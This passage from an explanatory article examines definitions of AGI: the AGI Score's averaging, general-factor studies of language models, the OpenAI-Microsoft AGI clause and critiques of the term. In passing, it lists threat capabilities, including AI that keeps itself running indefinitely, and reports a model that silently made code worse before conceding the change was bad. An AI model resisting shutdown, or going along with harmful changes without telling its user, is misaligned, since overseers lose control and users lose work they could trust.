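The formula is undefined when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With this floor, the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. A floor a million times smaller would give about 4%, so the 16% reflects the choice of floor more than GPT-5's abilities. The combined score is much less sensitive to the floor, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

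Fourati supports the lower total by noting that GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because percentages on two very different tests can be close by chance.

Each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores do, so the threshold for AGI is the same whichever one is used. But they give different distances to that threshold, so Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI depends on the choice of average. None of them measures the work that remains, because the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

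### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test of one ability in people may partly test a different ability in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott describe how models' scores dropped sharply when an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the change in size. The puzzles test reasoning in people, but in models they also test the ability to read a large grid.

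Human intelligence tests also rely on links between abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what these abilities share the general factor, or *g*. Because of these links, a fairly short test can predict a lot about a person. If an AI's abilities aren't linked this way, a strong result on one test is much weaker evidence about its other abilities.

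Krakauer looked for a general factor in language models by treating 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between test-takers. In people, this share is typically 40% to 60%. Among the 19 models with results on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, it was 90%.

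Part of this was progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share also fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this drop to specialization, as companies began to develop models in different ways, but each group had only seven models with complete results. The four models from after September 2024 show hints of a second factor, but they are too few to confirm it.

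Larger samples also point to a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They concluded that their factor was better described as achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, than as intelligence.

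These findings do not establish that the AGI Score is valid. Krakauer's core benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, but barely test hearing, vision or long-term memory. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, which suggests that the links are much weaker across a wider range of abilities.

A general factor in AI may also have different causes from the one in people. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes it to training data, model design, prompt wording and how models split up text, and concludes that CHC theory does not fit language models. This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a theorem without deriving it. The paper's observation that eight models all got perfect scores on a test of acquired knowledge is more useful, because it shows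 that the test cannot distinguish between them.

CHC theory is disputed even as an account of human abilities. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that he rejects the idea of *g* as a measurable aspect of the mind. Other researchers think test scores rise together because the tests draw on overlapping processes, or because abilities strengthen one another as people develop. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to published critiques of the theory but do not answer them in detail. They accept that reasoning tests may not predict a machine's other abilities as they do a person's, and they weight each ability equally to reflect "agnosticism" about which matter most. The AGI Score therefore relies on CHC theory mainly for its list of abilities, and could still be used if *g* did not exist.

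However, the list may be incomplete. Factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ, so it will miss an ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree, even though a machine may lack it. The LessWrong post describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly, made the code more confusing, and agreed that the change was a bad idea only when the user asked afterwards. A good colleague would have objected before starting. None of the ten abilities directly covers this kind of judgment.

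### What the score leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills, such as movement and touch, because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its body. They also exclude specialized knowledge that employers pay for, and they reject profit as a test because a narrow product can earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

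The score does not measure danger either. The paper lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create a pandemic virus, carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks, keep themselves running indefinitely, or do all the work of AI research without people. A system with no long-term memory might still be very good at hacking, so a low AGI Score is not evidence that a system is safe.

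## The Microsoft contract and the dispute over whether the term is useful

For almost seven years, a definition of AGI had legal force in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest outside investor. Microsoft would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies changed this AGI clause several times and published only part of it, so some of what is publicly known about it comes from journalists' accounts of undisclosed documents.

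### The 2019 license

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In the same announcement, OpenAI described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The software developer Simon Willison traces the AGI clause in the companies' contract from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

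The contract itself, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used a different definition. The 36-page agreement repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), but it changes "systems" to "a system", which suggests that one system must meet the standard alone. The contract's definition is otherwise as ambiguous as the Charter's. The lawsuit did not depend on what the definition means. According to The Information, a technology news site, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

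OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI stated on its website that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", Fortune reported in 2024. According to Ticong's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (2025), Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, and the contract barred it from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself.

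OpenAI could therefore have cut off its main investor by applying a definition with no test. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported on a later agreement, from 2023, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under this agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The documents put that total at about $100 billion, according to the passage Willison quotes. Because the threshold was based on the investors' returns, it probably served to stop OpenAI from ending the license before its technology could repay them.

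Accounts of the agreement conflict. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a board declaration, while the phrase "only when" makes it a requirement. The Decoder, a news site about AI, cited a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But in June 2025, Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* still said Microsoft would lose access to AGI under the current terms.

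The ability to earn $100 billion is also different from having earned it. An accountant can add up past profits, but judging a system's ability to earn future ones requires forecasting prices, costs and competition, and the two companies could easily disagree about the forecast. In late 2024 OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, while Microsoft's license ran only through 2030. The license would almost certainly have expired before OpenAI earned $100 billion. Because the test required only the ability to earn that much, OpenAI could have tried to meet it much earlier with a persuasive forecast.

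Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. A general system could also fail the test, because competition among several companies with equally capable systems could push prices so low that none of them ever earned $100 billion.

A good defense of using a profit threshold in a contract is that contract terms have to be checkable, whether or not they capture intelligence. A legal voting age does not measure maturity either, but election officials can apply it. The reported wording is harder to defend this way, because someone would have to judge whether a system has the "ability" to earn the profit. Being checkable also does not make profit a good definition of AGI. Two companies that only want an event they can check can choose a date or a sum of money without referring to AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did.

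### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business. Microsoft withheld it because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The companies settled on a compromise, which OpenAI (2025) published on October 28. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The verdict also mattered less than before:

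- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to hosting the service through which developers use its models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's license to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and would include models developed after AGI.

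Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to observe limits on computing power.

The panel was a safeguard against OpenAI's financial interest in declaring AGI early. But the companies did not disclose who would sit on it or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). So a definition existed, but the companies did not reveal whether it was the Charter's wording, the profit test or something else.

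They issued that statement on the day OpenAI announced an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that $35 billion of this would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The published terms neither confirm nor rule this out. According to GeekWire, securities filings list two events that would oblige Amazon to pay, a stock market listing and another that is redacted in the public version. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which doesn't exclude a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment. The redacted event may never matter, because OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported.

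On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement does not cover the rights to research methods, so by itself it does not prove that every link to AGI had ended.

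Brockman removed most of the remaining doubt in September when he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

### Objections that apply to every definition

According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the contract still depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a narrower goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but said they would define what that means when the time comes.

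Other critics want the whole field to stop organizing itself around AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

One trap for any definition of AGI is presenting a choice of values as a purely technical matter. Someone has to choose which abilities count, and the choice reflects what that person wants from AI. The Charter's definition is based on economically valuable work, while the AGI Score gives hearing and mathematics equal weight. Even a scale with several levels requires someone to choose a list of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to treat disputes over AGI as signs of conflicting values. They think disputed concepts can still be useful, since people also disagree about privacy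 and fairness, and the disagreement can be productive.

Their objection to generality is nearly as broad. They list eight things researchers mean by the word, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on material the system has not seen before. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays has to decide which diseases it should detect and how many cases it may miss, while the maker of a general assistant can leave those decisions to whoever uses it in a hospital.

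Two other traps apply mainly to people who use the term without defining it. A shared word can create an illusion of consensus, and a vague goal can lead to claims that no experiment could refute. The September claims that AGI had arrived are open to both criticisms. *Levels of AGI* is much less open to them, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit it with avoiding the illusion of consensus.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends pursuing many specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is hard to disagree with, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and researchers would have as much trouble telling whether they had reached it.

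In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it. They say the promise of AGI helps executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can hold Schmidt to that promise if AGI has no set definition or arrival date.

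Their account of the technology is outdated. They describe chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words, which is a poor guide to what a model like Astra can do. But their point about interests does not depend on that description, and the contract is good evidence for it, because both the $100 billion figure and the long fight over the clause were about money. A financial interest in a definition is a reason to have someone else apply it, which was the purpose of the 2025 panel, but it does not by itself make the definition wrong.

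### The objection to a single threshold

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of ability will bring sudden effects. They wrote that a declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently. Economic effects depend on companies finding uses for a system, reorganizing work around it and developing the other products it needs, which takes years. Danger depends on how much power a system has, which is not the same as how capable it is. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences.

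They consider the many competing definitions a symptom of this problem. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely connected to those effects.

This argument is strong against any yes-or-no definition of AGI. It is much weaker against a profile of abilities, or against a scale like *Levels of AGI*, provided nobody expects a jump in effects at each level. The AGI clause was a partial exception. Crossing its threshold would have had immediate consequences, but only because two companies had agreed to them.

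The argument has two gaps. A system that is good at hacking might gain power that nobody meant to give it, so capability and power are not fully separate. And AI that speeds up AI research can have large effects inside one company before hospitals and law firms reorganize. According to Siegler, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Siegler thinks this could matter far more than a declaration of AGI. But a system could transform AI research while still failing at many ordinary tasks, so this is a reason to track the automation of research directly rather than wait for AGI.

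### The case for keeping the term

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the Levels scale, defend the concept because people already use it to set goals, make forecasts and discuss risks. If researchers dropped the term, they would still disagree about these things and would need another term for AI with broad abilities.

Forecasts show both why AGI needs a definition and why agreeing on one is difficult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an expert survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey predates today's models, so the dates may be of little use, but they are 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same. A forecast of "AGI" that doesn't specify which event it means is close to meaningless.

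Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig defended the term differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones are vastly better. On this view, "general" systems differ in kind from programs built for one task. They also thought general intelligence should be scored on several dimensions.

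This use of the term avoids Kapoor and Narayanan's objection because it does not involve predicting any sudden effects. But it also makes the term unsuitable for most of what other people use it for. If AGI arrived by 2023, it cannot be a goal for research in 2026, and governments can learn little from its arrival about when to act.

### Criteria for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones does not propose another definition. The paper, first posted in June 2026, instead sets out how to judge whether a definition is fit to support a public verdict. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

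- Can someone turn the definition into a test that a system could fail, with a result that competent judges would agree on?
- Does it require a broad range of abilities, fixed before anyone sees the results?
- Does it specify whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the standard, including which people the system must match or beat?
- Does the threshold stay comparable over time, without changes that apply to results already in?

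A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones does not combine the answers into a single score, because a well-designed test could then hide a conflict of interest.

The Charter's definition rates "partial" on all five questions. Defining AGI as AI that beats people at many cognitive tasks does worse. It gets one low rating because it doesn't specify which people, and another because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

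Aguilera Briones then examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under that loosest kind of definition. It failed under the Levels scale, the AGI Score and definitions based on learning new skills. The evidence was inconclusive under the Charter's kind of definition. These results predate Astra. A single author also chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so it is not yet known whether other people would give the same ratings.

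The audit also applies to the Microsoft contract. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board would have decided whether AGI had been achieved, using wording from the company's Charter, and OpenAI stood to gain from the verdict. The 2025 panel added outside verification, but its members and criteria were undisclosed, so the public could not have checked its decision. If the $100 billion test had counted only profits already earned, it would probably have rated high on the audit's first question and low on the second, because profit doesn't require breadth.

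Aguilera Briones expects the dispute over AGI to continue however capable AI becomes, because calling a system intelligent is partly a value judgment. The criteria are meant only for deciding publicly whether AGI has arrived. A definition used to trigger safety precautions would need different priorities, since precautions should start early and some false alarms are acceptable.
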